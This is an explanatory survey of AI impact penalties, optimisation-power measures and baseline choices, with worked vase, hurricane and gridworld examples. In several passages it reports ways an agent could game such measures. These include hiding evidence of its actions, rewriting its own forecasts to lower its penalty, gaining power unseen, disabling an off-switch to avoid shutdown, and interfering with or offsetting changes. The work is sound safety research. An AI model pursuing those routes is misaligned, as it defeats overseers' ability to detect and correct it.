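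Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a reply to Armstrong's post. He predicted that an AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and push every listed variable back to the value it would have had without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI in control of the world could set the variables to whatever it liked. They hope that the attempt to gain control would show up in the variables before it succeeded. A list of variables cannot guarantee this, because an AI might gain power without noticeably changing any of them.

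### Changes that someone might care about

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals starts from the idea that if an AI has little impact, knowing whether it was on should not matter much. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions, each of which assigns a value to every possible world, and a large set ℱ of facts that are compatible with the AI being either on or off. The penalty is

R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

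where the maximum is over every utility function u′ in 𝒰 and every collection S of facts from ℱ. An AI scores low only if it makes little expected difference to any of the utility functions, whichever of the facts are known.

This solves two problems with the average causal effect. The $100 bet now counts as having an effect, because 𝒰 can include a cautious utility function, such as the square root of the number of dollars, which gives keeping the money a utility of 10 and betting it an expected utility of about 7.1. The lower switch of the staircase lamp also counts, because given the fact that the upper switch is up, the lower one determines whether the lamp is on.

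The penalty depends on which utility functions are in 𝒰. If the only function is "the vase is whole", shelving scores 0 and smashing scores 1. Adding "the vase is on the table" raises shelving to 1 as well. If 𝒰 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, it includes one that equals 1 in exactly the worlds the AI makes more likely, and the penalty (leaving the extra facts aside) becomes total variation distance. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) gives the general form of this result. With no limits on the functions, the distance is even stricter, and *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) dismisses it as not very useful in practice. Restricting 𝒰 to functions whose values in any two worlds differ by no more than a chosen distance between those worlds gives the earth mover's distance, so choosing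 the utility functions is closely related to choosing the distances.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could select functions likely to include what people value, and that designers could add many others as a precaution. They would exclude any function that assigns value directly to whether the AI is on. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one by 1,000 scales up its contribution to the penalty without changing the preferences it represents.

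### Traces and shapes

If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use this idea to measure how hard it would be to detect, from a later state of the world, that the AI had been on. An ideal reasoner with all the data might always be able to tell, so they ask how much of the data it would need. They give the reasoner a random share ρ of all the information in a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years on. R is the smallest ρ at which the evidence is expected to favour one hypothesis over the other by more than 10 to 1.

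Suppose the slice contains a million independent records, and each multiplies the expected odds that the AI was on by 1.001. The reasoner needs about 2,300 records to reach odds of 10 to 1, so R is 0.0023. If each record multiplies the odds by only 1.00001, the reasoner needs about 230,000, and R is 0.23. R is therefore higher for the AI that leaves weaker evidence of being on, so a designer would have to reverse the scale, for instance by using 1 − R, before subtracting it as a penalty.

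A larger problem is that how easily a change can be detected is a poor guide to how much it matters. An AI that changed the typeface on every shop receipt would be easy to detect from a small sample of records, while one that burned the only copy of a manuscript might be almost impossible to detect. The measure also rewards an AI for hiding evidence of what it did. A clumsy cover-up would not fool an ideal reasoner, but the AI has to estimate what such a reasoner would notice, and it may be wrong.

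Their last proposal compares only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their averages, spread and number of peaks, without matching up individual worlds. The reasoning is that many futures are possible without a powerful AI, while an unconstrained AI would narrow them to the outcomes it wants. In the table world, this measure doesn't distinguish doing nothing from smashing the vase, because the first leads to T for certain, the second leads to B for certain, and the two distributions have the same shape. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to shelve the vase would score higher than one that smashed it. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the weakness and warn that an AI might produce a distribution that looks normal but is concentrated on worlds optimised for its own goal.

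The following scores compare each action in T with doing nothing. The last column adds the 20 coin tosses to the description.

| Measure | Shelve | Smash | Smash, with coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest difference in any cell | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Earth mover's distance, with the distances chosen above | 1 | 100 | 100 |
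| Largest change in utility, if 𝒰 holds only "vase whole" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in shape, measured by entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Counting only what the agent can predict

None of this deals with chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had an enormous effect, but they think it should count as low impact, because any number of small events could have swung the election. They therefore count only effects that someone could have predicted.

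This makes the order of calculation important, as Armstrong explained in *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts, and switching on the AI completely scrambles its path. Each coast has a 10% chance of being hit whether the AI is on or off. If the AI estimates the two probabilities first and then subtracts, the difference is 0 for every coast. If it estimates the difference between the two *actual* futures, the difference is large, because there is a 90% chance that the hurricane hits a different coast. Naiff and Goel restate the coarse-grained measure as the expected size of the largest difference between two lists of features. Their version avoids the 1/N problem because it compares features instead of cells. But as written, it takes the difference before averaging, so it would still count the hurricane's changed path as a large impact.

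Counting only predictable effects also answers the worry about chaotic permissiveness. An AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city can predict where the hurricane will land, so the steering counts. Accidental changes to a hurricane's path don't count because the AI can't predict them.

Arbital objects that this confuses the world with the agent's knowledge of it, and asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. The answer depends on how outcomes are described. If a poison in the water supply of a million people is expected to kill ten of them, each person's risk of death rises by only 1 in 100,000. A measure that looks at one person at a time will barely register this. But the total number of deaths is quite predictable, so a measure that includes the total will register all ten. The objection is harder to answer if the AI has never checked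 whether the substance is poisonous, because it then predicts no deaths and the penalty discourages it from checking.

The score also depends on how well the agent can forecast. Suppose the breakfast AI gets a better model of the voter and learns that the other votes are tied. It can now predict that apricots will elect Alice, so the breakfast's score rises from near 0 to near 1, although nothing about the breakfast or the election has changed. Armstrong and Levinstein's utility measure takes the maximum over collections of facts, so if ℱ includes the tied vote and the voter's weakness for apricots, the breakfast gets a high score even if nobody knows those facts.

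This dependence on knowledge is reasonable for assigning blame. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame works in a similar way, and someone who knowingly decides an election with a bowl of fruit is more culpable than someone who does it by accident. But a penalty that depends on knowledge becomes stricter as the AI improves. A poor forecaster may do serious damage without being penalized, while nearly everything an excellent forecaster does would have large predictable consequences and so be penalized. Relying on prediction was supposed to prevent this saturation.

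The agent can also influence its own forecasts. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI could lower its penalty by changing its model of the world until it predicts that its impact is low. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a related concern about an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. They are not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its future versions. A separate forecaster that the AI could not alter would remove some of the incentive, but it would miss any effect that only the AI could foresee.

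### Who decides what matters

Someone has to choose the variables for the cells, the utility functions in 𝒰 and the distances for the earth mover. Even comparing shapes requires a distance between worlds in order to calculate an average or a spread. Naiff and Goel recount Armstrong's argument that physics can't make the choice for us, for example by ignoring atoms and tracking only large objects. An AI might work out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will differ significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

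All this supports Krakovna's doubt that a useful measure can be independent of human values. Naiff and Goel still think that an AI could learn what counts as impact more easily than it could learn human values in full. They argue that people who disagree about what is good can agree that something is a big change, as Gandhi and Hitler would have about the invasion of Poland. Where people disagree about impact, a cautious designer could count an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. An impact measure can also use stand-ins for the things people care about. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but if it disappeared, many things they do care about would change.

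*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to insure the actions of AI agents, using a contract to specify what is compared. Each action is compared with a no-op, but only on external components that the contract lists, such as financial ledgers, databases, legal commitments and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for at least one of these components and the agent cannot quickly and cheaply undo the change alone. The contract also fixes the no-op in advance, so that the operator can't pick a more favourable one after seeing the price. This is far more practical than comparing a billion variables, but much narrower, because damage to anything the contract doesn't cover, such as a vase, doesn't count as a side effect.

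## How far does an agent steer the world towards its own preferences?

Comparisons of whole worlds take no account of what the agent wants, so they can give the same score to a change that it planned and to one that it made by accident. Optimisation power counts only change in the direction that the agent prefers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking every possible outcome by the agent's preferences. The next step is to find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have come about by default, without any optimisation. The score of an outcome x is

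OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

An agent that gets an outcome in the best 1/1024 of the default distribution scores 10 bits, and one that gets an outcome in the best millionth scores 19.9. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are extremely rare. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. If an action can lead to several outcomes, its score is the average of their scores.

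In the table world, suppose the agent most prefers the vase on the shelf, then on the table, then broken. Suppose also that the default is to choose one of the three actions at random. Shelving then scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Doing nothing scores 0.58, because two of the three outcomes are at least as good as leaving the vase on the table. Smashing scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as a broken vase. For an agent with the opposite preferences, smashing would score 1.58 and shelving 0.

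When an outcome takes several steps to reach, the bits from each step can add up. If a taxi passes ten junctions with two exits each and only one route leads to the airport, a taxi turning at random gets there one time in 1,024. Each correct turn doubles the chance of arriving, so each contributes 1 bit to the total of 10. The bits may not add up when the agent trades one result off against another. Suppose it faces two separate tasks, each with eight equally likely results worth 0 to 7, and cares about the sum. The second-best result in one task scores 2 bits. But six of the 64 combinations have a sum at least as good as two second-best results, so the pair scores 3.4 bits instead of 4.

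### Ranks and utilities

The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so multiplying all the agent's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change the score. This is convenient because the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. But the ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. In the single task with eight results, a sure 6 scores 2 bits. A coin toss between 4 and 7 also scores 2 bits on average, because 4 scores 1 bit and 7 scores 3 bits. If the top result became worth ten trillion, the coin toss would be vastly better than the sure 6, but both would still score 2 bits.

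An obvious fix is to weight each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The score then depends on the share of this excess that comes, by default, from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. In the same task, the excesses add up to 28, of which the top result accounts for 7, so it scores 2 bits. If we add a ninth result that is worth −1,000,000 and never happens, the other eight all exceed it by about a million, so the top result accounts for about an eighth of the total and scores 3 bits. The score therefore depends on an irrelevant outcome that cannot happen, and the weights are now so nearly equal that weighting makes almost no difference.

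The alignment researcher John Wentworth converts utilities directly into bits by treating 2 to the power of an outcome's utility as proportional to a probability. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average length of a message that describes the outcome in a suitable code. The equivalence is exact, but each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so doubling the arbitrary scale of the utilities doubles the supposed optimisation.

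### Six conditions and what they imply

These failures suggest listing what a measure should do before choosing a formula. Let p be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes, pₐ the distribution after action a, and u the agent's utility function. Six conditions look reasonable:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u make only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying u by a positive number does not change the score.
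3. Adding a constant to u does not change the score.
4. If the action leaves expected utility at its default level, the score is 0.
5. If one action gives higher expected utility than another, it gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent tosses a coin, of any bias, to choose between two actions, its score is the correspondingly weighted average of theirs.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should not behave strangely and should reveal something that expected utility alone does not.

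The first six conditions rule out almost everything. By condition 6, an action's score must be an average of scores attached to single outcomes. By condition 5, averages of these outcome scores must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the outcome scores are the original utilities with a different unit and zero point. Condition 4 sets the zero point at the default, which leaves

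OP = (expected utility after the action − default expected utility) / k,

where k is a positive unit that can depend on p and u but not on the action. The impossibility is therefore that no measure can satisfy all seven conditions, because the first six permit only expected utility in new units. (Continuity can apply only where the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Shrinking the scale of any utility function brings it as close as one likes to complete indifference, where every score must be 0.)

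Yudkowsky's measure satisfies only conditions 2, 3 and 6. It is discontinuous because an agent that very slightly prefers the shelf to the table scores 1.58 bits for putting the vase on the shelf, while an agent indifferent between the two scores 0.58 bits. Another formula divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility. This violates condition 3, since adding 91 to every utility can turn a gain from 9 to 10, which scores 0.11, into a gain from 100 to 101, which scores 0.01.

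The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping condition 6. He starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores the agent's goals, such as the relative entropy D(p‖p′) between the default p and some other distribution p′. The agent's optimisation score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility as the agent did. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore the default level.

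The table lists utilities of 10 for a vase on the shelf, 9 for a vase on the table and 0 for a broken vase. The default is again a random choice among the three actions, and the unit k is the gap between the best and worst utilities.

| Behaviour in T | Yudkowsky, in bits | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve | 1.58 | 0.37 | ∞ |
| Do nothing | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
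| Toss a fair coin between shelving and smashing | 0.79 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Smash | 0 | −0.63 | −1.45 |

Yudkowsky's measure ranks the coin toss above doing nothing, although the coin toss has a much lower expected utility. Garrabrant's measure ranks all four correctly, but it is infinite for an agent that reliably gets its favourite outcome, because that agent rules out outcomes that the default allowed. Swapping the two distributions in the relative entropy would bring the score for shelving back to 1.58 bits, but the score would then be infinite whenever the default ruled out the shelf.

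### Taking the agent out of the world

All these measures need a default distribution, and it is hard to say where it should come from. Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they assumed that no optimisation was going on. A passenger in an unfamiliar city might be unable to predict which way the taxi driver will turn, but be 99% sure of reaching the airport. If the passenger's actual forecast is the default, the driver scores only about 0.01 bits. For the driver to score 10 bits, the passenger has to imagine the driver turning at random, while leaving the roads, the car and the airport as they are.

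That requires a boundary around the driver. Suppose the driver is following a navigation device. If the device counts as part of the rest of the world and the imagined driver still obeys it, the taxi arrives anyway and the driver scores almost nothing. If the device counts as part of the agent, the driver and device together score 10 bits. Removing all optimisation, as Yudkowsky's wording suggests, would remove too much, because people also designed the roads and the car. To decide what to remove, a program would already have to recognise agents. Optimisation power can therefore be used to confirm that something is an agent once somebody has marked it off from its surroundings, but not to find agents in an unmarked description of the world.

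The default also needs a list of possible outcomes. A program that always prints the smallest number it can will print 0. If the default is a random choice among all the numbers the printer allows, printing 0 scores 33 bits when the limit is ten digits and 66 bits when it is twenty.

To score a room-tidying robot in a controlled experiment, an experimenter can prepare many identical untidy rooms and leave the robot out of some of them. If one room in 2,048 becomes tidy without the robot, a robot that tidies its room scores 11 bits. But if the experimenter tries 1,000 rooms without the robot and none becomes tidy, the observed frequency is 0, which gives an infinite score. The experimenter can conclude only that the chance is probably below about 0.3%, so the score is probably at least 8 bits.

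The measure is infinite whenever the default gives zero probability to every outcome at least as good as the actual one. In the table world with a no-op default, the vase always stays on the table, so an agent that prefers it on the shelf gets an infinite score for moving it there. An agent that shelves the vase once in a hundred attempts and smashes it the other 99 times also gets an infinite average score. Complete descriptions of the world make infinite scores unavoidable, just as they made the relative entropy between worlds with and without an AI infinite, so this measure also requires coarse-graining the worlds first.

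Preferences can also cause saturation. Suppose a coin lands in some irregular pattern of heads and tails over 30 tosses. An observer who assumes that a hidden mind wanted exactly that pattern will find 30 bits of optimisation, and would have found 30 bits in any other pattern by the same reasoning. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should attribute a goal to a mind only if stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of events, which it does not do for a random string.

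### Random choices instead of an absent agent

Later work removes the infinite scores by changing the default. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask the analyst to name a decision in a causal model, and the default is a uniformly random choice at that point. The rest of the model stays the same, so nobody has to imagine a world without the agent. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

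MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log 1/n ) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions and n is the number of options at each. In a one-step problem, π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. It is random when β is 0, and it comes closer to always choosing the best action as β rises. MEG is thus the most that the hypothesis "this system is pursuing u", at any level of competence, improves on random guessing as a prediction of what the system does.

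MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can turn left or right and has cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits, and if it always does, it scores 1 bit. They prove that changing the unit or zero point of the utilities doesn't affect the score, that a random policy scores 0, and that the score can't exceed the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

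With the utilities in the table above, an agent that always shelves the vase scores 1.58 bits and one that always does nothing scores 0.33. An agent that always smashes the vase also scores 1.58, because MEG scores consistent pursuit of the worst outcome as highly as pursuit of the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign would fix this. Causal strength gave the agent that always smashes the vase 0, but MEG doesn't, because it compares the agent with random choice instead of with its own usual behavior. MEG's maximum score still rises if the designer lists five ways to smash the vase.

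MEG can also search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent. The class has to be restricted, because any agent that never varies is perfectly directed at the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define goals over chosen variables other than the actions, and they warn that the score may be misleadingly low if the agent cares about a variable that was left out. Distant goals are less of a problem, because if the agent can affect next year only through the state of the world next week, it must appear at least as directed at next week's state as at next year's.

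Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. The mouse affects the outcome if the model records how it gets there, but not if the model records only where it ends up. They also ask whether a mouse that wants cheese wants this piece, any piece or just relief from hunger, since each answer gives a different utility function. They are right that the score describes how well a model fits a system. The same is true of every measure so far, and an investigator who states the model can still learn from the fit.

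A more serious limitation for measuring influence is that MEG does not measure how much the agent changes. With two options, the mouse can score at most 1 bit, and so can an agent choosing whether to flood a city. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) goes further and adjusts for ability, using a scale on which random performance scores 0 and full use of the agent's capabilities scores 1. A model that builds a mediocre tower because it is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does its best. This suits a study of motivation, but a powerful system that made little effort would score lower than a weak one that tried hard.

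### What the agent doesn't care about

Suppose the agent in the table world only wants the table clear, so that it can put a box there, and doesn't care whether the vase ends up on the shelf or the floor. By default, a random action clears the table two times in three, so shelving the vase and smashing it both score 0.58 bits. An impact penalty should prevent side effects like the broken vase, but optimisation power doesn't count the damage because the agent is indifferent to it.

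Yudkowsky's physical account of optimisation explains why this will be common. Forcing a switch into the position that saves the world reduces disorder in the switch, so by the second law of thermodynamics the disorder has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. An optimiser creates order in the variables it cares about by moving disorder into the others. Nobody minds about the photon, but if an AI has an incomplete list of what people value, it can also put disorder into some of the things missing from the list.

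Garrabrant's version excludes side effects by design. If an agent shelves the vase and floods the street on the way, the flood adds to the total disturbance but not to the *smallest* disturbance that would have achieved as much, so it does not raise the agent's score. A safety measure would focus on these side effects, and a designer could measure them by subtracting Garrabrant's score from the total disturbance. The remainder would be the change that the goal did not require, but it would have the same problems as relative entropy, including infinite values.

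Subtracting optimisation power from an AI's reward would penalise success. An agent that wanted a clear table could lower its penalty by leaving the table cluttered more often, but not by moving the vase to the shelf instead of the floor. Ranking outcomes by the owner's preferences instead of the agent's would make the broken vase count as a worse outcome, but someone would have to write those preferences down, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

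The number of bits is also a poor guide to danger. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, points out that it measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good the solution is. An AI need not be feared if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the best human one but only slightly better. He suggests using the measures he had proposed for keeping an AI's impact low in reverse, to detect large departures from the status quo.

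## What should count as the agent's absence?

An influence measure measures a difference from a baseline, so its scores depend on which baseline is used. The baselines described so far are a world in which the AI's "on" signal never got through, a no-op for one time step, and a random choice among the agent's actions. Researchers working on impact penalties have studied the choice of baseline most closely, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to exploit whichever one the designer picks.

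### Never built, switched off, idle or replaced

Suppose a security robot stands motionless in a museum all night, and thieves stay away because of it. If absence means that nobody built the robot, thieves would have emptied the museum, so the robot has a large influence. If absence means that the robot was idle, nothing would have changed, because it was idle anyway, so it has no influence. If absence means that someone switched the robot off, the result depends on whether thieves could tell. If absence means that the museum hired an equally good guard instead, the robot makes no difference to the thefts.

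These four kinds of absence give the same answer when nobody reacts to the agent's presence, no process depends on its control, and nobody else would do its job. The table world meets all these conditions, but many real settings don't. Krakovna and colleagues treat "idle" and "switched off" as the same by assuming that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. Lindner and colleagues point out that "never deployed" is different, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest that doing nothing could mean outputting an empty string. But someone who gets an empty reply to an urgent medical question may be worse off than someone who never had a chatbot and phoned a doctor.

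Other proposals replace the agent with something that acts. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a baseline from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy for an agent that can hand any decision to a human. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from an existing policy. The insurance scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* replaces each action with the least committing one that serves the same intent, so "send email" becomes "save draft" and "execute trade" becomes a simulated trade.

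### Three baselines for a penalty

An agent with an impact penalty receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

at each step, where r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation measure and β is the weight of the penalty. Most work on such penalties uses one of three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken a no-op at every step.
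- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action, with all its earlier actions unchanged.

Suppose that, in the table world, a cat crosses the table at the third step and knocks off anything on it. The agent moves the vase from the table (T) to the shelf (S) at the first step and then does nothing. If the vase had still been on the table, the cat would have broken it (B).

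| After step | Actual state | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | T | T | T |
| 2 | S | T | T | S |
| 3 | S | T | B | S |

By the third step, each baseline is a different state. If the agent gets a penalty of 1 whenever the actual state differs from the baseline, its total penalty is 3 under the starting-state and inaction baselines, but only 1 under the stepwise baseline. An agent that never touched the vase would get no penalty under the inaction and stepwise baselines. Under the starting-state baseline, it would get a penalty of 1 after the cat broke the vase, so it would have a reason to shut the cat out.

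Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They observe that each baseline involves an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's real goals. With the starting-state baseline, the designer assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. With the inaction baseline, the designer assumes that processes already under way, such as people going about their work, will arrange it well. With the stepwise baseline, the designer assumes that these processes will keep adjusting to what the agent does.

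### Following both branches forward

Comparing only the present states under the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. At the step when it hits the ground, it breaks whether or not the agent acts, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent is never penalized for it.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The designer runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it lets go.

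Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with weights of (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on, which add up to 1. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage gets 81% of the weight of an immediate one. If the vase breaks ten steps later, the breakage gets 35%.

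Rollouts can make a large difference even when the delay is short. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The penalty is based on the change in how much the agent could earn from an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step it stays on. If it disables the switch at once, it could earn 1/(1 − γ). If it does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch at the next and earn γ/(1 − γ). The difference, and so the penalty for disabling the switch, is only 1. But if the rollout continues until the agent has shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in their experiments. The version of their agent without rollouts failed a test of this kind.

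A rollout also requires an assumption about what the agent does next. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In an inaction rollout, the agent does nothing after take-off, so the forecast includes a bad landing that the agent would have prevented. They suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy instead.

### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, which are simulations in which an agent moves around a small grid. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates it with experience. Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state), relative reachability (how much harder it has become to reach states in general) and attainable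 utility (how much the agent's ability to earn various auxiliary rewards has changed). Some versions discounted states that took longer to reach. Some counted only losses, while others also counted gains.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It explored less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best in the last 100 episodes. They measured performance by a score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what the designer really wants. A score of 1 is the best possible performance, and 0 is that of the undesired behaviour.

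These conditions favoured the penalties. The agents had perfect forecasts of what a no-op would do, and a designer who already had the hidden score could use it as the reward. A baseline that fails even with this help has a serious problem, but success is weaker evidence that a baseline works.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the sushi alone. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties brought the score down to 0. The meal would have been an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent removed the dish to prevent it. This behavior,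 in which an agent prevents changes it did not cause in order to lower its own penalty, is called interference.

Unreachability avoided interference only because its penalty was constant. The agent could not return to the exact starting state whatever it did, so it always received the maximum penalty of 1 and behaved as if it had no penalty. All the penalties with the inaction and stepwise baselines performed almost perfectly.

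In the Vase environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Under the inaction baseline, the agent isn't there to save the vase, so it breaks. After saving the vase, the agent keeps being penalized for the difference between a whole vase and a broken one. Agents trained with several of the penalties learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. In this behavior, called offsetting, the agent undoes the result of a completed task to return to the baseline.

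| Deviation measure | Interference in Sushi, starting-state baseline | Offsetting in Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses and gains | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Yes | Sometimes |
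| Attainable utility, discounted, losses and gains | Yes | Yes |

The undiscounted versions that avoided offsetting did so because the agent can still put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Taking the vase off makes no state unreachable, so there is no penalty to offset. Discounting creates a penalty because the broken state takes longer to reach once the vase is off the belt. Counting gains also creates one because a whole vase leaves more possibilities open than a broken one. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to incomplete learning.

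None of the penalties with the stepwise baseline caused interference in Sushi or offsetting in Vase. Some later work uses this baseline for similar reasons. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses it because the agent then receives only one penalty for each action and none for a no-op.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline fails on a winding road. If a self-driving car does nothing at a bend, it crashes and spills any coffee inside. An agent that steers safely round the bend but spills the coffee therefore gets no penalty for the spill, or for any other damage that the crash would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues describe this problem themselves. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, it does even worse, because steering round the bend is then a large deviation from the baseline and the agent is penalized for avoiding the crash.

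The inaction baseline seems safer when the car starts in the garage, because a car that never leaves doesn't crash. But Lindner and colleagues note that if an agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, the inaction baseline includes a crash too. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road. The spilled coffee would then count, but they say such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. The designer would have to do similar work for a robot surgeon or a power-station controller.

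### Some offsetting is useful

Krakovna later identified another problem with the stepwise baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020), she argued that a baseline that removes every incentive to offset cannot properly handle delayed effects, because preventing a delayed effect often means undoing something the agent did earlier.

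In one of her examples, an agent drives along a straight road to a destination. Once it accelerates, the car keeps moving unless the agent brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing. Suppose the measure gives a penalty of 100 for a change in whether the pedestrian is hurt and 0 for everything else. With rollouts and the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 100 when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, because in the forecast the car hits the pedestrian. By the time it nears the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no penalty. Braking adds another 100 if the measure counts changes for the better. With the inaction baseline, in which the car never set off, the agent gets a penalty of 100 for driving on and none for braking.

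The stepwise agent is thus penalized in advance for the harm it sets in motion, and preventing that harm later does not reduce the penalty. In another of her examples, an agent opens the front door to go to the shops. Under the stepwise baseline, it has no incentive to close the door behind it, even if strangers could walk in. The agent should close the door but should not undo the rescue of the vase, because the rescue was the purpose of its task, while opening the door was only a way to get to the shops.

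Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the results of the task. Instead of getting 50 once for moving the vase, the agent would get a reward for every step the vase is whole. Putting the vase back on the belt would then lose the agent more in rewards than it saved in penalties, as long as the reward per step was larger than the penalty per step. If the designer can't change the reward this way and the agent receives rewards only occasionally, the inaction baseline could restart from the current state at each reward. After the agent rescued the vase, the baseline would then include the rescued vase.

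Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore the harmful side effects of a completed task. Many tasks have no clear point of completion and give rewards along the way. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest using a causal graph of the task to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, which the agent should leave alone, and allowing it to offset everything else. This would distinguish the vase example from the door example, but someone would have to supply the graph, and they don't know how to extend the idea to tasks without a goal state.

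Naiff and Goel propose a compromise that limits offsetting by time. The agent chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. A robot fetching groceries would still have a reason to close the door, but not to undo something it did years ago. Undoing it could harm people who had since made plans around it. The designer has to choose the length of the period, and the comparison misses any harm that appears after the period ends.

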